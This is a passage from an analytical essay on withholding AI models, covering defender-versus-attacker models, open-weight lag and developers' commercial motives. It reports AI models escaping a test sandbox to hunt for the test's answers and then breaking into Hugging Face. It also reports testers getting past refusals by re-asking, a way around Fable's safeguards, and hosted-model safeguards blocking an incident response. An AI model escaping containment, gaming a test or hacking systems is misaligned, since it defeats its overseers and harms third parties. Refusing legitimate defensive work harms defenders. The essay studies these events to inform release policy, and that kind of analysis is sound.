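Shevlane and Dafoe thought the defenders would sometimes be large companies such as Facebook, whose own researchers could discover the same ideas. Commey considers the many defenders who are small organisations or volunteers. They have few ways around a restriction, whereas the attackers with the most money and skill may have several.

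In Commey's calculations, skilled attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random time. Each group's average wait is 1/λ years, where λ (lambda) is the rate at which it finds one. Commey's main example uses assumed rather than measured rates of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

The chance that someone is still waiting for the capability after *t* years is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate at which people in their group obtain it without a release. After one year, the chance is 39 per cent for a skilled attacker and 50 per cent for a defender. Immediate release would have given the capability to everyone still waiting, which at that point includes a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers. If the model is equally useful to both groups, withholding it has therefore deprived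 defenders of more benefit.

The result reverses if defenders have better substitutes. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, 82 per cent of attackers and 22 per cent of defenders would still lack a substitute, so release would have added 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders.

Even when skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, releasing the model may not be the better choice. Opportunistic attackers hardly look for substitutes, so withholding the model can stop them almost completely, while releasing it gives them nearly the full capability. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. If the difference is large enough, release can help attackers more than defenders, even though fewer attackers still lacked a substitute.

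Commey compares four policies, taking into account misuse by opportunists, the benefits of wider access and the permanent loss of control over published weights. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6 per cent |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3 per cent |
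| Keep access restricted | 18.3 per cent |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8 per cent |

These shares depend on the range of assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Keeping access restricted was best in 32.3 per cent of cases with a wider range and 7.7 per cent with a narrower one. The comparison between levels of opportunistic misuse is more informative. Restricted access was best in 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent of those with the most. The strongest case for a lasting restriction may therefore be that it stops many unskilled people, rather than that it delays a few skilled attackers.

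### The odds of a useful head start

Commey gives the probability that a defender-first window succeeds as:

**P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))**

- **P** is the probability that a typical defender has protection in place before the window closes and before attackers find a substitute.
- **μ** (mu) is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, so 1/μ is their average time.
- **λ** is the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute.
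- **τ** (tau) is the length of the window.

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that the defender would finish before the attacker if the window never closed. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's example, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, so defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then gives defenders a probability of about 0.11 of finishing first. Extending the window forever would raise this only to one in nine, or 0.111, because the defenders are so much slower than the attackers.

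The formula gives better odds with numbers closer to 2026 conditions. Landolt and colleagues cite an average repair time of about 63 days in the software industry. Suppose attackers find a substitute after 5.5 months on average, the midpoint of a measured lag in open-weight models, and the window lasts two months. Then μ is about 5.8 per year, λ is about 2.2 per year, and τ is one-sixth of a year. The probability of a useful head start is about 0.53.

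These inputs are only illustrative. An industry's average repair time doesn't describe any particular vendor, and the lag between two models' releases is not the time an attacker needs. But changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the illustration | Probability of a useful head start |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Attackers take twice as long to find a substitute | 0.57 |
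| The window lasts four months | 0.68 |
| The window never closes | 0.73 |
| Defenders take half as long to repair flaws | 0.76 |
| Defenders take a year on average | 0.13 |

Doubling the speed of repair helps more than extending the window forever. The last row better matches the situation of the volunteers in Project Glasswing, who had thousands of reported flaws still waiting for a recorded fix. They might benefit more from another programmer than from another month of secrecy.

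The formula assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later one. This assumption fits leaks, like that of LLaMA, better than independent development, which usually takes a while. If the substitute always arrived after exactly 5.5 months, the two-month window would have a success rate of 0.62 instead of 0.53. The formula also describes one typical defender. Even if half of all organisations repair a flaw in time, attackers can still use it against the rest.

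### What happens when both sides get the same model

Landolt and colleagues ask how a developer should release an AI model that both attackers and defenders want. In their three-player game, the developer first decides who gets the new model and when. A defender and an attacker then compete over a few software flaws for up to 48 rounds, each representing a week. In each round, each chooses one action, and a better AI model makes that action more likely to succeed.

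The defender has more to do than the attacker. It must find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write attack code, and it can also wait for the patch and work out the flaw from that.

Landolt and colleagues estimated how likely each action was to succeed with five AI models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. For example, they put the weekly chance of writing working attack code at 14 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 per cent with Mythos Preview. If a step has a 25 per cent chance of success each week, it takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these times, assuming that anyone without Mythos Preview uses Opus 4.6:

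| Who has Mythos Preview | Average time until the attacker has working code | Average time until the defender sends out a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If the model is withheld from everyone, the attacker still has code ready about a week and a half before the defender releases a patch. Giving it to both sides makes both faster, but the attacker's lead grows to about three weeks. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out about a week and a half before the attack code is ready. The difference in access between the two sides therefore matters more than the level of access they share.

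Landolt and colleagues found the same pattern in the complete game. As both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses hardly changed. They compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice must run just to stay in the same place.

For Mythos Preview, the developer's best policy in the game was to give defenders exclusive access for 24 rounds, or about 168 days. This reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated success rates at random, some period of early access for defenders was best in 80 to 95 per cent of trials, depending on which new model the developer was releasing.

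That result is less secure than it looks because the success rates are estimates, not direct measurements. They came from a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all simulated with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The panel used real test results, but five personas of one language model are likely to make the same mistakes. The random trials varied the estimates only as much as the panel's answers differed.

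Landolt and colleagues also had to assume the costs, because they had no public figures for what a developer loses by waiting. They chose a cost from the range where the best window was longer than zero but shorter than the whole game. They stress that the result supports early access as a strategy, not a precise number of days. The best window fell to 12 weeks when the game had one flaw instead of two, and Anthropic's partners had thousands to deal with.

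The most important omission is the possibility that the attacker gets the new model from a leak, or an equivalent one from a rival. OpenAI had a model with similar scores within about a month, though with safeguards. If attackers needed 5.5 months on average to find a substitute, as in the earlier illustration, there would be only about a 37 per cent chance that they wouldn't find one within a 168-day window.

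The game does support Commey's formula on one point. Of the abilities Landolt and colleagues tested, writing and testing patches had the greatest influence on the number of successful attacks. This suggests that a developer should help defenders fix flaws as well as find them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

How long withholding a model can reduce harm depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

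The estimate comes from matching open models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on networks, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The longer simulations are weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

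Safeguards did little to slow the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2, and about $85 with either of the two Claude models.

These tests can't show how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. In July the Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 performed significantly below the latest models with strong hacking skills.

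Later estimates of the lag in general ability vary widely. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put it at about 4.4 months (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to American chips and finding it harder to train on the answers of American models. In December, the engineer Sebastian Raschka found that most leading open models were two to six months behind when released, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind (HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*). These estimates are based on different tests, so they don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

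Many people who can download a model can't run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and the recommended set-up has at least 64 specialised AI chips. In September the best open model that fitted on a single server scored ten points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. A government or a large criminal group may therefore have an adequate substitute long before a small hospital does. Commey worries about this inequality, though it also slows down petty criminals unless they can rent access.

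### When safeguards stop the defenders

Defenders can be blocked from using a model even when it is on general sale. From 9 to 13 July 2026, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. They had escaped from the sandbox meant to contain them and were looking for the test's answers. After investigating, OpenAI mainly blamed an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

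Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them understand a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried leading commercial models, but the requests included real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

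The staff investigating the attack had faced stricter safeguards than the attacking models had. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that they said would usually take days. This also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the log inside the company.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider that allowed every request from someone claiming to be investigating an attack would soon be helping attackers too. Hugging Face advised defenders to set up a capable model on their own computers before they need it. Commey suggests that providers could also offer an emergency service to responders whose identity they have checked in advance, and record everything those responders do.

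The incident shows that safeguards can block urgent defensive work, but not how often they do. Nobody has published how often hosted models refuse such requests, or compared GLM-5.2 with them on the same log. Hugging Face also had more AI expertise and equipment than most attack victims. A smaller company might have had no substitute and been forced to read the log by hand.

### When a hold helps, fails or backfires

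| Result | Typical conditions |
|---|---|
| The hold helps | Defenders can repair the weakness, have the people to do it, and finish before attackers find a substitute. Or the hold stops many opportunists who would not look for one. |
| The hold fails | The dangerous attackers already have a substitute, defenders can't use the time, or the technology was less dangerous than its developer feared. |
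| The hold backfires | Defenders lose more access than attackers do, or restrictions push users towards tools that nobody monitors. |

The same hold can have several of these results at once for different people, as restricting Mythos Preview may have done.

The evidence that withholding a model pushes people towards unmonitored tools is mostly indirect. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who can't get a model through official channels will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and software they can run in private. Some people certainly do. In one survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. But workplace bans and chip export controls differ from a developer's decision to withhold a model, so these cases don't show how often withholding one would have this effect.

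A hold is more likely to reduce harm if the developer ties its end to progress in repairs. Commey recommends milestones such as tested patches and a certain coverage of open-source software. The developer should reconsider the hold if a new foreign model appears, the cost of running existing models falls sharply, or the promised repairs are not delivered. Without these conditions, a developer that profits from the hold might find reasons to extend it.

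A different argument for withholding a technology applies when the harm would be irreversible and there is no known fix. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV after decades of work, so publishing instructions for making a similarly difficult virus might do little to help defenders. Withholding such instructions is meant to limit the number of people who could cause a disaster. Each additional year without a disaster is a benefit, even if defences don't improve.

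Commey accounts for this argument by adding a one-time cost for publishing weights that nobody can recall. The hardest case for withholding a model is one in which a hostile state already has a substitute, so withholding only affects everyone else. In that case, release is better if its yearly net benefit exceeds the expected irreversible loss multiplied by a discount rate, which Commey sets at 35 per cent a year. If release would bring a net benefit of $10 billion a year, withholding is better when the expected irreversible loss is more than about $29 billion. A 1 per cent chance of a $3 trillion disaster exceeds that threshold, with an expected loss of $30 billion, but a 0.5 per cent chance does not.

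Nobody can precisely estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Supporters of caution can argue that this uncertainty is a reason to wait, since a developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them after learning more. But waiting is useful only if somebody studies the danger in the meantime, and the delay hurts defenders who could have used the model. The case for withholding is strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic, defenders would gain little from access, and few people have another way to get the capability.

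## What can a developer gain by holding a product back?

A developer that holds a product back can gain publicity, a higher price, protection from copying, political influence or a powerful tool for its own staff. It may also hold the product back because it lacks the computers to serve more customers. In most cases, these motives probably exist alongside a real fear of harm.

| Motive | What the developer gains | Evidence that would reveal it |
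|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Attention, and a name for having the most powerful product | Advertising that boasts of the danger, or claims that go beyond its test results |
| Scarce computing power | Time to add computers without admitting a shortage | Limits on its other products at the same time, and wider access once it has more computers |
| Protection from copying | A longer lead over rivals | Restrictions that affect competitors more than likely criminals |
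| Revenue | Higher prices, or a market reserved for itself | Blocks on profitable uses instead of dangerous ones |
| Influence over regulation | Rules that suit it better than its rivals | Lobbying that doesn't match its public warnings |
| Private use | Faster work by its own staff | Heavy use in-house of a model it won't sell |

Such evidence can show that a motive was present, but not that it decided the matter.

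### Apple's "weapon"

In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under US export limits. Apple used the restriction in a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the computer, according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*. The narrator said that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time in history, and that PCs with Intel's Pentium chips were "harmless" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*).

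The government had not classified the Power Mac G4 as a weapon. The Commerce Department controlled fast computers as dual-use goods and rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450-megahertz G4 a rating of 2,775 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), in force four weeks before the launch, let civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia receive computers rated up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. Exporters had to notify the government first if the rating was above 2,000 MTOPS. Agencies then had ten days to demand a licence, according to the White House (2000).

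Steve Jobs, then Apple's interim chief executive, said the company was prohibited from exporting the G4 to more than 50 nations. The rules did not actually prohibit sales to most civilian buyers, but Apple would have had to file a notice for every sale, on a form that the government expected to take about 45 minutes. This was a serious obstacle to selling a computer in shops. An Associated Press article excerpted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) reported that Apple could not market the G4 in those countries until the rules changed in January 2000.

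The government had announced that change before the G4 went on sale, so Apple was boasting about a restriction that it wanted removed and that was due to end within months. The advertisement shows that a company can use a government's caution to make its product look better than a rival's. It is not evidence of why companies hold products back, because Apple had not chosen the restriction.

Anthropic's announcement that it would restrict Mythos Preview drew wide coverage, but publicity was also part of the company's stated safety plan. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the company had to speak publicly because the security industry "needs to understand that these capabilities may come soon", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Publicity helps both a sincere warning and an advertisement, so the amount of coverage can't show which one this was.

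### Scarce computers and a high price

Anthropic was reportedly capping customers' use of its existing models when it restricted Mythos Preview. Demand had grown fast. An article in Mint puts the company's annualised revenue at $30 billion in early April 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. A company in that position might lack the capacity to offer a large new model to everyone, and calling the model too dangerous to release sounds better than admitting to a shortage.

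The price of Mythos Preview, five times that of Anthropic's Opus model, fits this explanation because a high price discourages use. But Anthropic may also have charged more because the model cost more to run, or because nobody else sold anything as good.

Later prices help to separate these explanations. In June Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for both the restricted Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 for a later model, which only vetted users can get. So by the summer Anthropic had enough computers to sell a similar model to the public, and it wasn't charging extra for the restricted one. A shortage of computers may have contributed to the April decision, but it explains the later restrictions poorly.

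The $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised its partners was a small sacrifice. At its April revenue rate, the company took in that much in about 30 hours, and credits cost the seller less than their face value.

### AlphaFold 3 and the market for drugs

Google DeepMind withheld the code of AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and openly gave a commercial reason. The program predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including potential drugs. *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code, although DeepMind had released the code of the previous version. Scientists could use a free web server for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). The server did not let them test how proteins would behave with potential drugs, according to an extract on Human Progress from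 *Nature*'s reporting.

DeepMind held back the use of AlphaFold 3 closest to the business of Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off that designs drugs. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president, said the company wanted to give scientists access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", according to Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*.

Safety came up mainly when *Nature* had to defend itself. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that biosecurity was among the factors the journal considered when authors wanted to withhold code. At DeepMind, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, after the company had consulted more than 50 experts, that the program could be "safely released" and did not materially increase risk compared with other available tools. They were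 assessing a launch through the server, so this doesn't prove that publishing the code would have been equally safe. Bryce Johnson, writing in Undark, pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code. By contrast, when it withheld parts of another program, AlphaMissense, in 2023, it said that it wanted to prevent unsafe uses.

Withholding AlphaFold 3 also made the paper harder to check. Roland Dunbrack, one of its reviewers, had repeatedly asked for the code but had not received it. He and nine other scientists protested in a letter to *Nature*, and by 28 May the letter had more than 1,000 signatures. DeepMind soon promised to release the program for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November, according to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. Anyone could download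 the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could request the weights.

The protest therefore won access for academics but left the commercial market protected. Isomorphic has since become more secretive, announcing a stronger drug-discovery system in February 2026 but keeping it entirely private, according to Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*. The company had drug-development deals potentially worth billions of pounds. Open programs had nearly matched AlphaFold 3 by then, so publishing the new system in detail might have given away Isomorphic's lead.

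### Secrets that protect a lead

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, then said that competition was a stronger reason for the secrecy than safety. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, reported that the secrecy was primarily to stop rivals from quickly copying the model. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but would become more important as models grew more capable (Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). Few developers are this candid, and readers of the technical report alone could not have known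 how much weight OpenAI gave to each reason.

A third gain may have been avoiding copyright lawsuits. Vincent asked whether OpenAI was hiding its training data for that reason. Sutskever answered that the data was technology, like the rest of the model, and did not reply when asked whether it contained pirated material.

Rivals can also copy a model by training on its answers, which is much easier when anyone can buy access. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that this threatens the whole business. OpenAI and Anthropic have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that other developers, mainly Chinese ones, then imitate and give away. Restricting access to a model limits how many people can collect its answers. But Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview included Google and Microsoft, which also build AI models, so fear of copying can't fully explain its choice of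 partners.

Anthropic's first rules for Fable 5 are better evidence of a wish to hinder competitors. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said it would make the model less effective for people building advanced language models, without notifying them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but the rule would have slowed its competitors whether or not that reason was sincere. Anthropic soon replaced this with a plan to pass such requests to an older model and tell the user.

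### Models that only the developer uses

A model that the public can't use can still speed up its owner's work. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. The reasons they gave were mostly commercial:

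| Reason for keeping such a model private | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 |
| Limited computing power | 10 |
| Security, or fear that the capability would spread | 6 |

One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, so a developer would gain more by using the computing itself than by selling it to customers. But pressure to earn revenue came up in ten interviews as a reason to release. The participants were making predictions, and 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, so the interviews don't show how common each motive is in practice.

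By August 2026 Anthropic had at least one such model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company's staff used "Model 2" heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company said that it routinely trained exploratory versions for its own use, and did not present Model 2 as held back for safety reasons.

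In November an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, described a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Many employees thought some unreleased models were too powerful to release safely, according to Yeni Safak's summary, *Models seen as too powerful to release*. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow or withhold releases even when this was costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. In the summary, neither company addressed what it gains from using models privately. That gain can be large, since an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

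Whether a developer looks insincere for using a model it withholds from the public depends on the danger it describes. If it fears that criminals will misuse the model, it can let its own staff use it without contradicting itself. If it fears that the model will act against its operators' wishes, keeping the model in-house removes only part of the danger. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, had been undergoing an internal test.

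### Warnings and regulation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would hurt start-ups. The theory is that a large company can afford to comply with strict rules and its smaller competitors can't. A member of the New York Assembly made nearly the opposite complaint in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), saying that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the reverse. The legislator suspected that companies warn of danger and then fight the rules. Comparing each company's warnings with the bills it supported and opposed would test both claims.

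In June 2026 the government acted on the danger, and neither leading company liked the result. Anthropic contested the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. It argued that the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards that had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the limited release the government had requested for its next model was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). If Anthropic had hoped its warnings would bring convenient rules, they had not yet done so. Both companies apparently preferred to decide for themselves when to hold a model back, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement, wanted to control their sales, or both.

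### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

Altman, who heads Anthropic's main rival, had an obvious interest in calling its approach to Mythos "fear-based marketing", but others with less to gain have made a similar case. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic would not release the data that outsiders needed to check its claims. Anthropic built the model, ran most of the early tests and benefited if people thought the model brilliant. Two months after describing Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public, it was publicly selling a version of the model's successor. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September both companies were preparing share sales that could break records, and a reputation for unmatched technology helps a company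 sell shares.

Some of these points are weaker than they look. Schneier also asserted that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, which is hard to know without the data he had asked for. Independent tests had found a clear advance in exploiting flaws. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards. Critics can fairly ask whether two months was long enough, since somebody found a way around Fable's safeguards within days.

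One of the three main replies from Anthropic's defenders is that the company gave up sales by keeping its best model from most customers. This is true, but nobody has published an estimate of the lost sales, and the loss would have been smaller if Anthropic lacked the computers to serve those customers anyway.

Another reply is that competitors joined Project Glasswing. Mint took the participation of Google and other large software developers as a sign that the threat was credible, because a competitor has little reason to help Anthropic advertise. However, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had other reasons to take part. They could earn money from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered through their cloud services, and partners got free credits to search their own software. Their participation suggests they found the model useful, which is a weaker claim than that they agreed it was too dangerous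 to sell.

The third reply is that OpenAI did much the same thing. Within weeks of Altman's remark, it restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders. In September it announced that its next model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of hacking skill and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. This undermines Altman's criticism more than Schneier's, because OpenAI may have acted out of concern about the danger or because Anthropic's announcement had gone so well. The worry seems to have been real among staff, since a source told Axios that researchers had "a lot of real concern" after AI agents broke out of their test environments (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

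### Does calling a product dangerous sell it?

Critics who accuse developers of fear-based marketing assume that it works. No published study appears to have measured whether calling an AI model dangerous raises demand for it, the developer's valuation or the public's trust. A good study would compare sales and enquiries after such a warning with those after a similar model is released without a warning.

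Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled before it announced Mythos Preview, so the announcement did not cause that rise. A warning can also cost a company money, because officials who believe a model is dangerous may order it off the market and cautious customers may avoid it. Apple's advertisement and Anthropic's reputation for safety make it plausible that presenting a product as dangerous can help sell it, but nobody seems to have established how often this happens or how much it is worth.

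### The profit in releasing too early

A company can also profit by releasing a dangerous product too soon and calling it openness. Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion gave artists and researchers a free tool, and also gave a small company a way to win users from OpenAI and Google. Evidence of such a motive might include skipped safety tests or a release date moved forward to beat a rival.

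Early release brings data as well as customers. OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT's users to improve GPT-4, and Kahn thought reaching hundreds of millions of people first could give it a lasting advantage. Stratechery cites an estimate that a $200 subscription bought $8,000 worth of use of Anthropic's models, and suggests that access to real-world data is a major reason for the discount. A developer that holds a model back gives up some of that data and may find it harder to raise money, because investors want to see growing sales. One start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the leading laboratories had to raise another $20 billion every year, and that "holding a model back is expensive".

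### Why motives are usually mixed

Commey's formula for a private developer is profit minus the share of the harm that the developer takes into account. It shows how several motives can combine in one decision. In an invented example, a company is deciding whether to wait six months before releasing a model. Waiting would prevent $2 billion of expected harm to other people, and the company counts 10 per cent of that harm.

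| Effect of waiting six months | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Lost sales | −$500 million |
| Its share of the harm avoided | +$200 million |
| Publicity, higher prices and private use | +$350 million |
| Total | +$50 million |

The company waits both to avoid harm and to gain commercially. If it had ignored the harm, waiting would have cost it $150 million, and without the commercial gains, waiting would have cost it $300 million. In either case it would have released the model at once, so neither motive alone is the real one.

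If the company had counted all $2 billion of the harm, it would have waited without any commercial reward. Companies rarely bear the full cost of misuse, so they usually have too little reason to wait, and the profit from holding a product back can partly make up for this. That profit can also lead a company to withhold a harmless product. In this example, the company would hold back even a harmless model if publicity and higher prices were worth $600 million.

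People inside a company may not make this calculation consciously. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in their safety reasons, and that those reasons also happen to be good for business, partly because they attract researchers who share the belief. An employee who joined a company for its mission and owns shares in it may never have to choose between the two motives. They could sincerely but mistakenly deny that money had influenced a decision.

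## Which signals separate a sincere hold from a commercial one?

The most useful signals are actions that would hurt a developer more if its product were harmless than if it were dangerous. Giving up sales can be one of these, but only if the developer had enough computing power to serve the customers. Written rules, outside tests and published failures also help, because they make a false claim easier to expose. No signal can show how much a developer cares about safety, because a company that wants to prevent harm may behave exactly like one that only fears lawsuits.

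### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can recognise productive workers before hiring them. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, counting money, time and effort, and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

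Meeting an education requirement of *y* raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs the less productive workers *y*, so they won't meet it if *y* is more than 1. It costs the more productive workers only *y*/2, so they will meet it if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches them nothing useful. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

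A hold can work in the same way. In an invented example, a developer gains 100 if it is believed and loses 160 in sales if it holds its product back. If the product is dangerous, the hold also saves the developer 100 in expected liability, such as lawsuits and fines. The last two columns show what changes if the developer has so little computing power that it could have made only 20 in sales.

| Effect of the hold | Dangerous product | Harmless product | Dangerous, scarce computing | Harmless, scarce computing |
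|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | −160 | −160 | −20 | −20 |
| Liability avoided | +100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Being believed | +100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Total | +40 | −60 | +180 | +80 |

When computing power is plentiful, only the developer of the dangerous product holds it back. When it is scarce, both developers hold their products back, so observers learn nothing from the hold. With these numbers, observers can use a hold to distinguish the dangerous product from the harmless one only if the lost sales are between 100 and 200. Below 100, the harmless product is worth holding back too, and above 200, both developers release their products.

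Outsiders usually don't know how much computing power a company has to spare. Suppose they think the product is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and computing power is equally likely to be scarce or plentiful. Suppose also that the company always holds back a dangerous product, but holds back a harmless one only when computing power is scarce. A hold should then raise their estimate of the chance that the product is dangerous from 50 to 67 per cent. Proof that the company had computing power to spare would raise it to 100 per cent, and proof of a shortage would return it to 50.

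Spence assumed that job applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. A large AI developer announces several models a year to the same customers and officials, so a false alarm could make them doubt its next warning. This gives the developer a reason to be truthful, although it can also profit from a reputation for caution.

### Why a warning alone proves little

A company gives up almost nothing by saying that its product is dangerous. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed such cheap talk, in which a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver who then decides what to do. They found that the sender reveals the truth only roughly, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides want similar things.

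The following example uses a formula from *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024). Suppose a product's danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the developer wants the public to react as if the danger were 0.1 higher than it is. The public can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would inflate it. The most the developer can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The public then reacts to the average of the range, which is 0.65 if the danger is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below.

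A developer that knows the danger is 0.2 would like the public to react as if it were 0.3. The public reacts at 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high", so the developer honestly says "low", which brings the reaction closer to 0.3. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the public could not believe any message. Wolitzky notes that a sender who always wants the same response may be unable to convey anything, which would apply to a company that always wants its product to sound powerful.

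*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. A developer's warning moves towards the second, more believable end as it becomes easier for others to test.

### "Decoding Intentions" and the four kinds of cost

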